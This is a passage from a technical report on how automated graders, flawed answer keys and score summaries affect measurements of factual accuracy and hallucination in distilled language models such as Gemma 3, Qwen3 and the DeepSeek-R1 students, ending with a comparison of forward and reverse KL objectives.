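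With 60 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of disagreement runs from nearly 0% to about 9%. The paper doesn't report how many of the 60 answers were wrong, and only wrong answers can show whether the grader is too lenient. If ten were wrong and the grader caught them all, its lenient error rate could still be as high as 26%. The check is reasonable for that study, because the models found most of the hidden facts. But it gives little assurance about using the grader on a student that gets 970 of 1,000 answers wrong.

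*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) includes a larger check. The study compared models before and after a change in training, much as a distillation study does, and used GPT-4o to grade the answers. Two of the researchers graded 235 responses by the same criteria. GPT-4o agreed with one of them on 90.2% (a kappa of 0.81) and with the other on 86.0% (0.73), while the two researchers agreed with each other more often, on 95.7% (0.92). The paper's average kappa of 0.82 includes the agreement between the two researchers, and without it the average is 0.77.

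Disagreement on 10% to 14% of answers is large compared with the effect the study reports, an average rise of 7.4 percentage points in wrong answers after training. The effect can still be real, because grading mistakes that are equally common before and after training shrink a difference rather than create one. But the paper doesn't report how often the disagreements occurred for each version of the model, or in which direction they went. GPT-4o was instructed to accept a response if any part of it agreed with the correct answer, so it might have graded chatty responses differently from plain ones.

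In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) report whether grading errors raise or lower scores. They asked models about Korean fire-safety rules and compared GPT-4o's grades for its own answers with human grades.

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

False rejections were 10.8% of all answers, or 15% of the 72.0% that people accepted, which is the strict error. False acceptances were 0.9% of all answers, or about 3% of the 28.0% that people rejected, which is the lenient error. Although the grader agreed with people 88.3% of the time, it would have put the model's accuracy at 62.1% instead of 72.0%. Many of the false rejections came from short reference answers, because GPT-4o tended to penalize responses that were more specific than the reference. These responses were long and open-ended,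 but the same could happen to a student model that has learned from its teacher to elaborate.

Agreement figures also depend on what the human labelers judged. Ibrahim and colleagues applied the grader's criteria and could see the reference answer, so their figures measure how well GPT-4o applies a reference answer. The labelers in the EVOUNA test checked the facts independently, so a grader that correctly applied a wrong reference answer counted as mistaken.

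### When the key is wrong

Faulty answer keys are common enough to matter. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the sampled answers marked incorrect in EVOUNA are factually correct, while only about 4% of those marked correct are false. They also audited the reference lists for 52 of the pilot questions and found 11 partly wrong and 3 that they couldn't resolve. Some lists gave only part of the answer, such as where a river ends when the question asked for both its source and its end.

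While building SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues checked SimpleQA's reference answers against the cited pages and against answers from models that could search the web. Of 1,218 questions, they removed 101 non-numerical ones that were ambiguous or whose sources pointed to different answers, and another 44 whose numerical answers did not agree to within 5%. These removals made up 12% of the questions, but that figure isn't an estimate of the original benchmark's error rate, because the team had already favored questions that three strong models all missed, and models are especially likely to miss a question whose reference answer is wrong. Some of the removed reference answers may also have been right.

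Removing the 145 questions raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 56.5. If the model had failed all of them, the score would have risen to about 61. A rough calculation suggests that the model had matched the old answer key on about a third of the removed questions. This calculation treats the score as plain accuracy and ignores the reference answers that Haas and colleagues corrected.

Errors in the reference answers lower a strong model's score by more points than a weak model's. Suppose 10% of the references are wrong and neither model gives an answer that matches a wrong reference. A teacher that would score 40% with correct references then scores 36%, and a student that would score 3% scores 2.7%. The measured gap between them is 33.3 points instead of 37.

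One easy way to find suspect reference answers is to list the questions that several strong models miss. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this as a rough indicator of flawed items in GSM8K. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both missed the same 28 of its 1,319 problems, but only 10 after an automatic system had rewritten the problems and computed new answers. For questions about obscure facts, the list would be much longer because strong models simply don't know many of the answers, and someone would have to check each question on it.

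### From error rates to a score

If a is the share of questions that a model truly gets right, s is the grader's strict error and l is its lenient error, the expected score is

observed score = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)l

The first term is the share of answers that are correct and accepted by the grader, and the second is the share that are wrong but accepted. With the binary judge's rates, a student that gets 3% of questions right and answers the rest wrongly scores about 5%. Its correct answers contribute 0.03 × 0.802, or 2.4%, and its wrong ones contribute 0.97 × 0.027, or 2.6%, so about half of the answers credited to it are wrong. A teacher that gets 40% right scores about 34%, and only about 5% of its credited answers are wrong.

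| Grader | Student's score | Teacher's score | Gap | Share of student's credit from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 3.0% | 40.0% | 37.0 | 0% |
| Exact match | 1.5% | 7.8% | 6.3 | 64% |
| Binary judge | 5.0% | 33.7% | 28.7 | 52% |
| FactForm | 9.8% | 41.1% | 31.3 | 72% |
| BEM | 40.9% | 57.6% | 16.7 | 94% |

BEM gives a score of 41% to a student that is right only 3% of the time. That is 71% of its teacher's score, when the true figure is 7.5%. FactForm has the lowest average error of the nine graders, and its score for the teacher is nearly right, but it more than triples the student's score. The average gives equal weight to accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones. This makes it a poor guide to choosing a grader for a model that is usually wrong, because accepting wrong answers then matters far more. The stricter binary judge does better for such a model.

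A grader gives the right score when its two kinds of mistake cancel out, which happens at a true accuracy of l / (s + l). For the binary judge, that is 12%. The judge overstates the accuracy of models below this level and understates the accuracy of models above it, so a student and a teacher on opposite sides of 12% look more alike than they are. If the judge's error rates are the same for both models, the observed gap in accuracy is the true gap multiplied by 1 − s − l.

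The formula also counts refusals as wrong answers, but a student that declines gives the grader fewer wrong answers to mark correct by mistake. Suppose the student still gets 3% of the questions right but answers only 27% wrongly and declines the other 70%, and the grader never credits a refusal. Its score under the binary judge is 3.1%, compared with 5.0% for the student that always guesses. With BEM's error rates, the scores are 13% and 41%. A lenient grader therefore rewards guessing even when all the extra guesses are wrong.

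Strict errors, in which the judge rejects correct answers, raise the measured hallucination rate mostly for stronger models. Suppose a teacher gets 40% of questions right and 30% wrong and declines the other 30%, so its true hallucination rate is 50%. If the binary judge marks some of the correct answers wrong, the measured rate rises to about 55%. The cautious student's rate stays at about 28% because it gives so few correct answers that the judge could reject.

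### Correcting the score

Solving the formula for a gives an estimate of the true accuracy:

a = (observed score − l) / (1 − s − l)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with the error rates estimated from human-labeled answers. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same estimator from the expected score. For the guessing student, (0.05025 − 0.027) / 0.775 gives back 3%.

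The lenient error, l, is itself an estimate. If people had labeled 112 wrong answers and the grader had accepted 3 of them, the 95% confidence interval for l would run from about 0.6% to 7.6%. An observed score of 5% would correct to 5.5% at the low end of that range and to a negative number at the high end, so the correction can't show whether this student knows 5% of the facts or none of them. Measuring a lenient error of 2.7% to within half a percentage point would take about 4,000 labeled wrong answers.

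*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator, 1 − s − l, is small. For exact match on the EVOUNA answers, the denominator is only 0.169, so a one-point error in the observed score becomes an error of about six points in the corrected score.

For a weak student, it is easier to check the credited answers by hand. If the student answers 1,000 questions, the binary judge credits about 50, of which 24 are correct and 26 are wrong. A person could check all 50 in an afternoon and remove every lenient error. About 6 correct answers would remain among the 950 rejected ones, and a random sample of the rejected answers would show whether the strict error is much larger than expected.

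Another option is to have people grade a random sample of the student's answers and have the automated grader score all of them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes one such method, PPI++. It starts from the human-graded accuracy on the sample, then adds a fraction of the difference between the grader's score on the full set and its score on the sample. The fraction depends on how closely the grader's scores track the human ones. If people find 3% correct in the sample, and the grader gives 5.5% there and 5.0% overall, the estimate drops from 3% by at most half a percentage point.

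PPI++ needs new human labels for every model. The Rogan–Gladen correction can reuse old ones, but only if the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on the new model's answers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relies on this kind of assumption. It used a language model to decide whether points from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. The set used to measure the language model's error rates had no pairs of human reviews, and applying the rates to such pairs is described in the 2026 paper as "a plausible but untested assumption".

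The assumption is less likely to hold for a distilled student. A strong model that doesn't know who governed Assam might name a different governor, which a grader can easily reject. A student might give a slightly wrong name, such as "Sri Prakash", or swap two digits of a date, and a grader is more likely to accept those errors. A grader could also accept fewer wrong answers from a student, since a tiny one may produce nonsense that any grader would reject.

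A grader's error rates can even differ between two versions of the same student. Suppose distillation adds no facts but makes the wrong answers more plausible, so that the binary judge's lenient error rises from 2.7% to 6%. The score then rises from 5.0% to 8.2%, and a paper could report a gain in factual accuracy of more than three points when the whole increase comes from wrong answers that the judge marked correct.

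### Planting errors

An evaluator can test a grader on near misses by giving it answers that are slightly wrong. Cheng and colleagues use a check of this kind on their rewritten math problems. A language model judges five answers to each problem in shuffled order, two as computed by the program and three slightly altered. To alter an answer, they shift a whole number by a nonzero amount or change any other number in proportion to its size. The problem passes if the model judges at least four of the five answers correctly.

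To pass a problem, a judge must get at least four of five judgments right. A judge that accepted everything would get two right and one that rejected everything would get three, so neither could pass. A judge that tossed a coin would pass about 19% of problems. On 50 problems with human judgments, the four-out-of-five rule led to one false acceptance and three false rejections. Requiring all five removed the false acceptance but raised the false rejections to 14.

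Cheng and colleagues use the judge to check the answers. With closed questions and a verified key, the same procedure can check the grader, because any wrong verdict is the grader's mistake. The evaluator writes harmless variations and false answers for each reference and mixes them together. Four of the running examples might look like this:

| | Should pass | Should fail |
|---|---|---|
| A | 24 June 1896 | June 24, 1869 |
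| B | twenty-five | 52 |
| C | 2111578 | 2,611,578 |
| E | UMass Amherst | UMass Boston |

The false number for C must be outside the accepted range, since a planted error inside it would test the rule rather than the grader. Example D can't go in either column until the evaluator decides whether "Sri Prakash" is the same name. The answers should also appear in the student's usual style, both as bare phrases and in full sentences, since a grader may miss a wrong digit more often in a long, confident reply.

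Planted errors take almost no effort to make, so a test can include enough of them to measure the grader's error rate on each type separately. For changed dates, as with hand-read samples, the grader must reject all of at least 299 examples before the upper limit on its error rate falls below 1%.

These rates can't be used directly in the formula, because the planted errors won't occur in the same proportions as the student's real ones. The evaluator has to read a sample of the student's wrong answers and weight each rate by how often that kind of error occurs. Suppose the grader accepts 1% of unrelated wrong answers, 2% of changed digits and 10% of garbled names. If 80% of the student's wrong answers are unrelated to the truth, 10% have changed digits and 10% are garbled names, the lenient error is 2.0%. If distillation changes the mix to 50%, 20% and 30%, it rises to 3.9%, although the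 grader is the same.

The same hand-read sample is a good source of errors to plant. A tester would probably think to swap two digits, but might not think to spell a name correctly once and then change it later in the same answer.

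## What benchmark scores of released students show

Anyone can download a released student and ask it a few thousand closed questions, so benchmark scores are the most plentiful evidence about factual errors in distilled models. They are also easy to misread, because different summary figures computed from the same grades can rank two models in opposite orders, and because most released students can't be compared with an otherwise identical model trained without distillation.

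### Five summaries of the same grades

Suppose a model answers n questions, of which c are correct, i are incorrect, p are partially correct and a are not attempted. Benchmarks without a partial grade have p = 0. The usual summaries are:

- accuracy = c / n
- correct given attempted = c / (c + i)
- F-score = 2c / (n + c + i)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- net index = 100 × (c − i) / n

The F-score is the harmonic mean of the first two measures, simplified for benchmarks without a partial grade. Jackson and colleagues introduced the net index as the "Omniscience Index", which runs from −100, when every answer is wrong, to 100, when every answer is right.

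Ko and colleagues tested many open models on KoSimpleQA, their benchmark about Korean culture, and on the original English SimpleQA. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the percentages they report.

| Test | Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F-score | Hallucination rate | Net index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KoSimpleQA | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.8% | 98.4% | 0.7% | 0.8 | 99.3% | −97.6 |
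| KoSimpleQA | Gemma 3-27B | 28.3% | 71.7% | 0.0% | 28.3 | 100% | −43.4 |
| SimpleQA | Gemma 3-27B | 9.5% | 90.2% | 0.3% | 9.5 | 99.7% | −80.7 |
| SimpleQA | Llama 3.1-8B | 1.7% | 9.4% | 89.0% | 3.0 | 9.6% | −7.7 |
| SimpleQA | Llama 3.1-70B | 12.9% | 21.8% | 65.3% | 19.1 | 25.0% | −8.9 |

(The numbers in the model names are parameters in billions.)

On KoSimpleQA, Gemma 3-27B gets about 35 times as many questions right as Qwen3-0.6B, but its hallucination rate is slightly higher. Someone choosing between the two by hallucination rate alone would therefore pick Qwen, which is almost never right. Gemma's rate is 100% because it guessed on every question it did not get right. A model that got 99 of 100 questions right and guessed wrongly on the last would have the same rate.

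Accuracy alone is misleading too. On SimpleQA, Gemma 3-27B has more than five times the accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B, but it also gives nearly ten times as many wrong answers. Readers need to know both how often a model is right and how often it answers wrongly instead of declining to answer.

The combined measures reflect a judgment about how bad a wrong answer is. On SimpleQA, Gemma 3-27B ranks well ahead of Llama 3.1-8B by F-score but far behind it on the net index. The 8-billion-parameter Llama also ranks above the 70-billion one on the net index, although the larger model gets more than seven times as many questions right. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version of the index could subtract half a point for a wrong answer instead of a whole one. With that change, the larger Llama would score 2.0 and the smaller one −3.0. The size of the penalty also determines when a guess raises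 the expected score. The guess must have a more than one in two chance of being right if the penalty is a full point, and more than one in three if it is half a point.

The net index also equals 100 × [A − h(1 − A)], where A is accuracy and h is the hallucination rate. A weak student's accuracy is close to zero, so its index is roughly the negative of its hallucination rate. A student that answers 2% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the rest scores −96. Doubling its accuracy would raise the score to −92, while training it to decline half of the questions it can't answer would raise it to −47. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues first tested.

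A model's hallucination rate can change sharply when the same questions are put in another language. Ko and colleagues translated KoSimpleQA into English and ran the models again. Llama 3.1-8B declined to answer 2.1% of the questions in Korean and 69.7% in English, so its hallucination rate fell from 98% to 25%, while its accuracy rose only from 5.3% to 6.7%. A hallucination rate measured in one language with one prompt may therefore not carry over to another test.

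### Which models are students

Gemma 3 and Qwen3 each come in several sizes and include distilled models, but their developers used distillation at different stages of training.

Google DeepMind trained all four Gemma 3 models as students, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). Distillation began in pretraining. For each token of text, the developers sampled 256 candidates from a vocabulary of about 262,000, weighted by the teacher's probabilities. They set the probabilities of all other tokens to zero, rescaled those of the sampled tokens to sum to one, and trained the student to match the result. A token with a teacher probability of 5%, like the wrong year in the Racim example, would almost certainly be in the sample, so the student could still learn the teacher's uncertainty. After pretraining, the developers distilled the students again, from a large teacher already tuned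 to follow instructions, and also used reinforcement learning.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes distillation only after pretraining. The students are the models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, plus Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token. They went through sequence-level distillation, then on-policy distillation. The teachers were Qwen3-235B-A22B and the much smaller Qwen3-32B, which is the top model on the usual Qwen3 size chart.

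This difference affects where each student's facts came from. A Gemma 3 student learned its pretraining text through its teacher's probabilities, whereas a Qwen3 student had already finished pretraining, and had presumably picked up most of its facts, before this distillation started. The Qwen3 developers credit distillation for their small models' strong results, but their tests of the finished models include no short-answer factual benchmark like SimpleQA.

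### Scores by size

Ko and colleagues ran both model families on both tests, and the hallucination rates are again calculated from their percentages. The Qwen3 models answered without writing out any reasoning first.

| Model | Role | KoSimpleQA accuracy | KoSimpleQA hallucination rate | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-1B | Student | 2.2% | 99.1% | 1.9% | 97.9% |
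| Gemma 3-4B | Student | 6.6% | 99.6% | 4.2% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 3-12B | Student | 17.2% | 99.9% | 5.5% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 3-27B | Student | 28.3% | 100% | 9.5% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Student | 0.8% | 99.3% | 1.0% | 94.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Student | 1.6% | 99.3% | 2.1% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | Student | 3.2% | 99.0% | 3.1% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Student | 5.3% | 99.3% | 4.0% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | Student | 9.0% | 98.8% | 5.2% | 95.3% |
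| Qwen3-32B | Teacher | 10.5% | 98.9% | 5.7% | 98.3% |

Accuracy rises with each increase in model size, in both families and on both tests. The hallucination rate barely changes, and any differences tend to be increases in the larger models. The smallest models' slightly lower rates on SimpleQA may come from broken text rather than caution, since the test's grading prompt can count such text as "not attempted".

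The Gemma accuracies are probably reliable, because they are all within a point of Google DeepMind's own SimpleQA scores for the four sizes, which are 2.2, 4.0, 6.3 and 10.0.

The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* also includes scores for the previous generation. Gemma 3-4B scores 75.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems, while the much larger Gemma 2-27B scores 55.6. On SimpleQA, however, the newer model scores 4.0 and the older one 9.2. The changes between generations improved math far more than factual recall. At 27 billion parameters, scores rose by 33 points on MATH and by less than one point on SimpleQA.

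More surprisingly, none of the three larger Gemma 3 models declined more than 0.4% of the questions on either test, even though Google DeepMind included training examples that encourage hedging and refusal. It reports that these examples improved its factuality metrics.

Asking the models how sure they are doesn't help much. Ko and colleagues asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer, then measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For Gemma 3-4B the gap was 92 points, and the model was right about 7% of the time, so its stated confidence must have averaged around 99. The gap for Gemma 3-27B was 70 points, which implies an average confidence of about 98. The larger model is better calibrated because more of its answers are right, while its stated confidence is almost the same.

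Scores also depend on whether a model reasons before it answers. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-14B rose from 9.0% to 12.0% on KoSimpleQA, above the 10.5% its teacher scored without reasoning. Qwen3-0.6B stayed at 0.8%. On the English translation, no Qwen3 model gained more than a point. Ko and colleagues think that reasoning helps a model produce facts it has stored but fails to express in its weaker language. Reasoning can't supply facts that the model never stored, which fits the smallest student's unchanged score.

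### A wider range of models

AA-Omniscience covers more models and more practical subjects, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Each model is instructed that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, so the benchmark's hallucination rates aren't comparable with those above.

Among open models, Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy rises clearly with the number of parameters but the hallucination rate does not consistently fall, so the pattern in the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families is not unique to them. Some small models did unusually well on the net index. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, for example, beat models of similar and larger size. It could do so without answering more questions correctly, because a low-accuracy model's net index depends mostly on how often it declines to answer.

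The same separation between accuracy and hallucination rate appears among large models. In the first results, from 2025, GPT-5 at its high setting got 39% of questions right with a hallucination rate of 81%, and the cheaper Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16% right with a rate of 26%. GPT-5 scores about −10 and Haiku about −6 by the formula above.

Leading models have since improved on both counts. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies that it gets about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it gets 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

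A student's older score can't be compared with these scores because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores even though the models hadn't changed. Comparing a student from 2025 with a current model requires running both on the same version of the benchmark.

### Before and after distillation from DeepSeek-R1

Charts of scores by model size don't include the same model without distillation. The checkpoint a student started from is a closer comparison. The best-known examples are the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a large model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek used sequence-level distillation, fine-tuning six smaller models on about 800,000 samples for two or three passes through the data.

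For a fair comparison, the "before" model has to be the one DeepSeek started from. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists them:

| Student | Starting checkpoint |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct |

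The two smallest students began as versions of Qwen2.5 specialized in mathematics. Comparing them with the general Qwen2.5 models would therefore confuse the effects of distillation on their knowledge with those of the earlier mathematical training.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, tested four of the six, along with Qwen3-14B. They asked all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and 17,944 TriviaQA questions, the latter without the accompanying passages. Qwen3-32B graded the answers to both tests with the 2024 SimpleQA prompt.

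| Student | SimpleQA before | SimpleQA after | TriviaQA before | TriviaQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1 | 5.2 | 64.3 | 58.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 7.4 | 64.1 | 63.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 | 3.9 | 63.2 | 47.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 | 16.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.8 | 5.2 | 60.6 | 62.3 |

Every student lost accuracy on at least one test, though three of the ten comparisons show a gain. The 8-billion-parameter Llama student lost the most, 16 points on TriviaQA and nearly half of its SimpleQA score. The teacher, DeepSeek-R1, scored higher on SimpleQA (28.5) than DeepSeek-V3 (23.8), a related model without the reasoning training, so the students' losses aren't simply inherited from the teacher.

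The starting checkpoints for the first three students match DeepSeek's list. DeepSeek started from the instruction-tuned version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but Yao and colleagues label it a base model, meaning one without instruction training. They use the right checkpoint for Qwen3-14B but group it with models that learned only from a teacher's text. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes a second training phase on text written by the student, so the Qwen3-14B result doesn't isolate the effect of sequence-level distillation.

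Whether distillation looks harmful can depend on which model the student is compared with. Yao and colleagues gave the base version of Llama-3.1-8B three worked examples, and it got 7.2% of SimpleQA right. Ko and colleagues report 1.7% for Llama 3.1-8B, presumably the instruction-tuned version, since it declined 89% of the questions. The R1 student's 3.9% is just over half the first score but more than double the second. Differences in grading probably don't explain the gap, because the two studies report nearly the same score for Qwen3-32B without reasoning, 5.8% and 5.7%. The instruction-tuned model may have declined many questions it could have answered correctly.

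Yao and colleagues treat a fall in accuracy as an increase in hallucination, but they don't report how many questions the models answered wrongly and how many they declined to answer. Accuracy would also fall if a student had learned to say "I don't know" more often.

Students may lose some accuracy without losing facts. Yao and colleagues had Qwen3-32B check wrong answers for two faults. The first was repeating the same flawed line of thought, sometimes until the model ran out of space and never answered. This appeared in 17.9% of an R1 student's wrong answers on TriviaQA, compared with 5.8% for a larger model whose training had also included reinforcement learning. The second was giving an answer that contradicts the preceding reasoning, which occurred in 1.7%. In their example, a student settles on Freddie Keppard as founder of the Red Hot Peppers but then answers Fred Hager. The band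 was Jelly Roll Morton's, so their reference answer, Keppard, appears to be wrong too.

They also argue that students lose internal information about which of their answers are right. To test this, they trained a small classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would answer correctly. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, they report a fall in classifier accuracy from 63.2% to 47.2%. Those figures are identical to the model's TriviaQA scores, and nine of the paper's ten classifier figures match a TriviaQA score. A copying error seems likely, so this part of the argument needs checking before anyone relies on it.

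### A second study with much larger losses

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, report much worse results on different tests. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, the model writes an answer and a fine-tuned GPT-3 judges whether it is truthful. HalluQA is a similar test in Chinese, with GPT-4 as the judge. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, the model must choose the correct one of two candidate answers.

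| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 | 38.4 | 32.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.9 | 11.6 | 3.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 | 36.7 | 12.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8.8 | 14.6 | 4.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 18.2 | 24.8 | 20.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 19.7 | 33.5 | 26.9 |

These comparisons pair each student with an instruction-tuned model of the same size, but DeepSeek did not start from any of those models. The mismatch is greatest for the 7-billion-parameter student, because it began as a mathematics model. The drop from 36.7 to 6.9 therefore combines the effects of the different training each model received after pretraining.

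The 7-billion-parameter student scored 11.6% on HaluEval, although a model that had forgotten every fact should still get about 50% by choosing between the two answers at random. If it had picked at random whenever it gave a usable answer, only about 23% of its outputs would have been usable. Failures to finish or to follow the required format seem a more likely explanation than missing facts, especially as the undistilled models also scored below chance. Li and Ng ran every model at a temperature of 1, while Yao and colleagues used 0.6 for the R1 students. A higher temperature makes sampling more random, which gives long reasoning more chances to go wrong.

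Another result in the paper supports this reading. Li and Ng used their own reinforcement-learning method to train Qwen2.5-7B-Base on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 math problems. Its HaluEval score rose from 48.0 to 83.0, far more than the facts in those questions could account for, so the score seems to depend heavily on how a model handles the task. Li and Ng call the share of false judgments the hallucination rate. By that definition the 7-billion-parameter student would have a rate of 88%, but this isn't the rate defined above and is weak evidence of how often the student invents an answer.

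The two studies disagree about both the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, and the size of the students' losses. Yao and colleagues found that R1 was more accurate than DeepSeek-V3 on both of their tests. Li and Ng found it worse on all three of theirs, scoring 51.8 on HaluEval against V3's 70.6. Both results could be right, because recalling an obscure name is a different task from rejecting a popular myth or judging two candidate answers. R1-Distill-Llama-8B is the only small student with a "before" score in both studies. It kept about three-quarters of its earlier score on TriviaQA and a third on TruthfulQA. For closed-book recall, the Yao figures are the better evidence, because the tests ask for facts directly and most of the checkpoints match.

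### Size, data and distillation change together

None of these comparisons separates the effect of distillation from other differences between the models. In the Gemma 3 family, Google DeepMind trained the larger models on more text: 2 trillion tokens for the 1-billion-parameter model, 4 trillion for the 4-billion, 12 trillion for the 12-billion and 14 trillion for the 27-billion. The rise in accuracy could come from more parameters, more text or both. All four models are students, so the family has no undistilled model for comparison.

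In Qwen3, every dense model up to 14 billion parameters is a student, and the 32-billion one is not. Because Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B differ in both size and distillation, we can't use the small gap between their scores to measure how much distillation helped or hurt.

Training text can matter more than model size. Kanana 1.5-2.1B, a model from a Korean developer, answered 14.6% of KoSimpleQA correctly, compared with 10.5% for Qwen3-32B, which is about 15 times larger. On the English SimpleQA, Kanana scored 1.7% and Qwen3-32B scored 5.7%. Ko and colleagues suspect that the Korean models saw more Korean text in pretraining, though developers seldom publish the details.

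Comparing a student with its own starting checkpoint keeps the size and pretraining text fixed, but it doesn't separate the teacher's effect from that of further training in general. DeepSeek's students also began to write long reasoning before each answer. Isolating the teacher's contribution would require training a control copy of each starting checkpoint without the teacher. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they worked only with released models and couldn't control for such factors. The better choice of teacher can also depend on the length of training. In an experiment in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, a smaller teacher produced a better student after short training, while a larger teacher did so after long training. That experiment measured how well the student predicted text, not how many facts it got right.

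### Scores near zero

When a student scores near zero on a benchmark, the score can reveal little about how many facts it lost in distillation. Qwen3-0.6B scored 1.0% on SimpleQA, or about 43 of 4,326 questions. If distillation had erased a tenth of the facts it could recall, the score would have dropped by about four questions. An evaluator would need roughly 150,000 questions for each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1.0% to 0.9%, treating the two sets of answers as independent. Some of the 43 credited answers may also be wrong, and a grader that wrongly accepted 1% of the student's answers could have produced the whole score.

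The scores of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B show that a loss of knowledge can go undetected on a hard test. Its TriviaQA score fell from 64.3 to 58.6 after distillation, a relative drop of about 9%. The same relative drop on SimpleQA would lower its score from 5.1 to about 4.6, a difference no larger than the uncertainty from the choice of questions. The reported SimpleQA score rose to 5.2, so someone who ran only that test would conclude that distillation had left the student's knowledge intact.

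Easier questions and multiple-choice tests leave more room to measure a change. For example, the undistilled Qwen3-0.6B-Base scores 52.8 on MMLU, where guessing would score 25. However, a student whose multiple-choice score stays steady may still invent more dates when it writes its own answers.

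## Experiments that isolate what distillation does to factual recall

Controlled experiments can separate the teacher's effect from the effects of model size and training text, which comparisons of released students couldn't do. Their results seem to disagree, since some distilled students recall fewer facts and others invent less. Most of the disagreement arises because the tasks differed, mainly in whether the student had to recall a fact or could read it in a supplied passage.

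### Three explanations

Researchers have offered three main explanations for the wrong facts in distilled students' answers, and more than one can hold at once.

A small distilled model may make factual errors because it has too few parameters to store all the facts its teacher knows. If so, a model of the same size trained without the teacher should recall facts no better, and a student as large as its teacher should be able to store them all.

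The knowledge mismatch explanation attributes the errors to the training answers. If the teacher's reply gives Racim's birth year as 1896 and the student has not stored this fact, the student may learn the general habit of giving a year whether or not it has stored one. Such a student should attempt more questions after distillation and get more of them wrong. Training answers that match the student's own knowledge should avoid the problem.

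One possible explanation is copied overconfidence, in which the student learns to answer as readily as its teacher. Firm answers are reasonable from a teacher that is right 90% of the time, but not from a student that is right 10% of the time. Evidence for this explanation would be a student that is as confident as its teacher but much less accurate.

### Forward and reverse KL on a missing fact

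The training objective also affects which facts a student can learn. With q(a) and π(a) again as the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token a, the two common divergences are:

forward KL = Σ q(a) ln [q(a) / π(a)]

reverse KL = Σ π(a) ln [π(a) / q(a)]

Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it is large when the student gives low probability to a token that is likely under the teacher. Reverse KL weights by the student's probability instead, so it is large when the student gives high probability to a token that is unlikely under the teacher.

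The difference matters most for a fact the student lacks. For example, the made-up teacher from the start of the report gives "96" a probability of 80% and "69" a probability of 5%. One training step changes each token's raw score, which the model converts into a probability. He and colleagues derive the size of this change for both objectives. Leaving aside temperature, it is q(a) − π(a) for forward KL and π(a) × (reverse KL − ln [π(a) / q(a)]) for reverse KL, where q(a) is the teacher's probability for token a and π(a) is the student's.

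| Student's probabilities | Forward push on "96" | Reverse push on "96" |
|---|---|---|
| "96" 25%, "69" 60%, other 15% | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| "96" 0.1%, "69" 84.9%, other 15% | 0.80 | 0.009 |

When the student already gives the correct year moderate probability, forward and reverse KL push that year's score up about equally. When the student gives it almost no probability, the push from forward KL is nearly 90 times as strong. Reverse KL still lowers the score of "69", so it makes that wrong year less likely without teaching the student the correct one.

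### Random tables as facts

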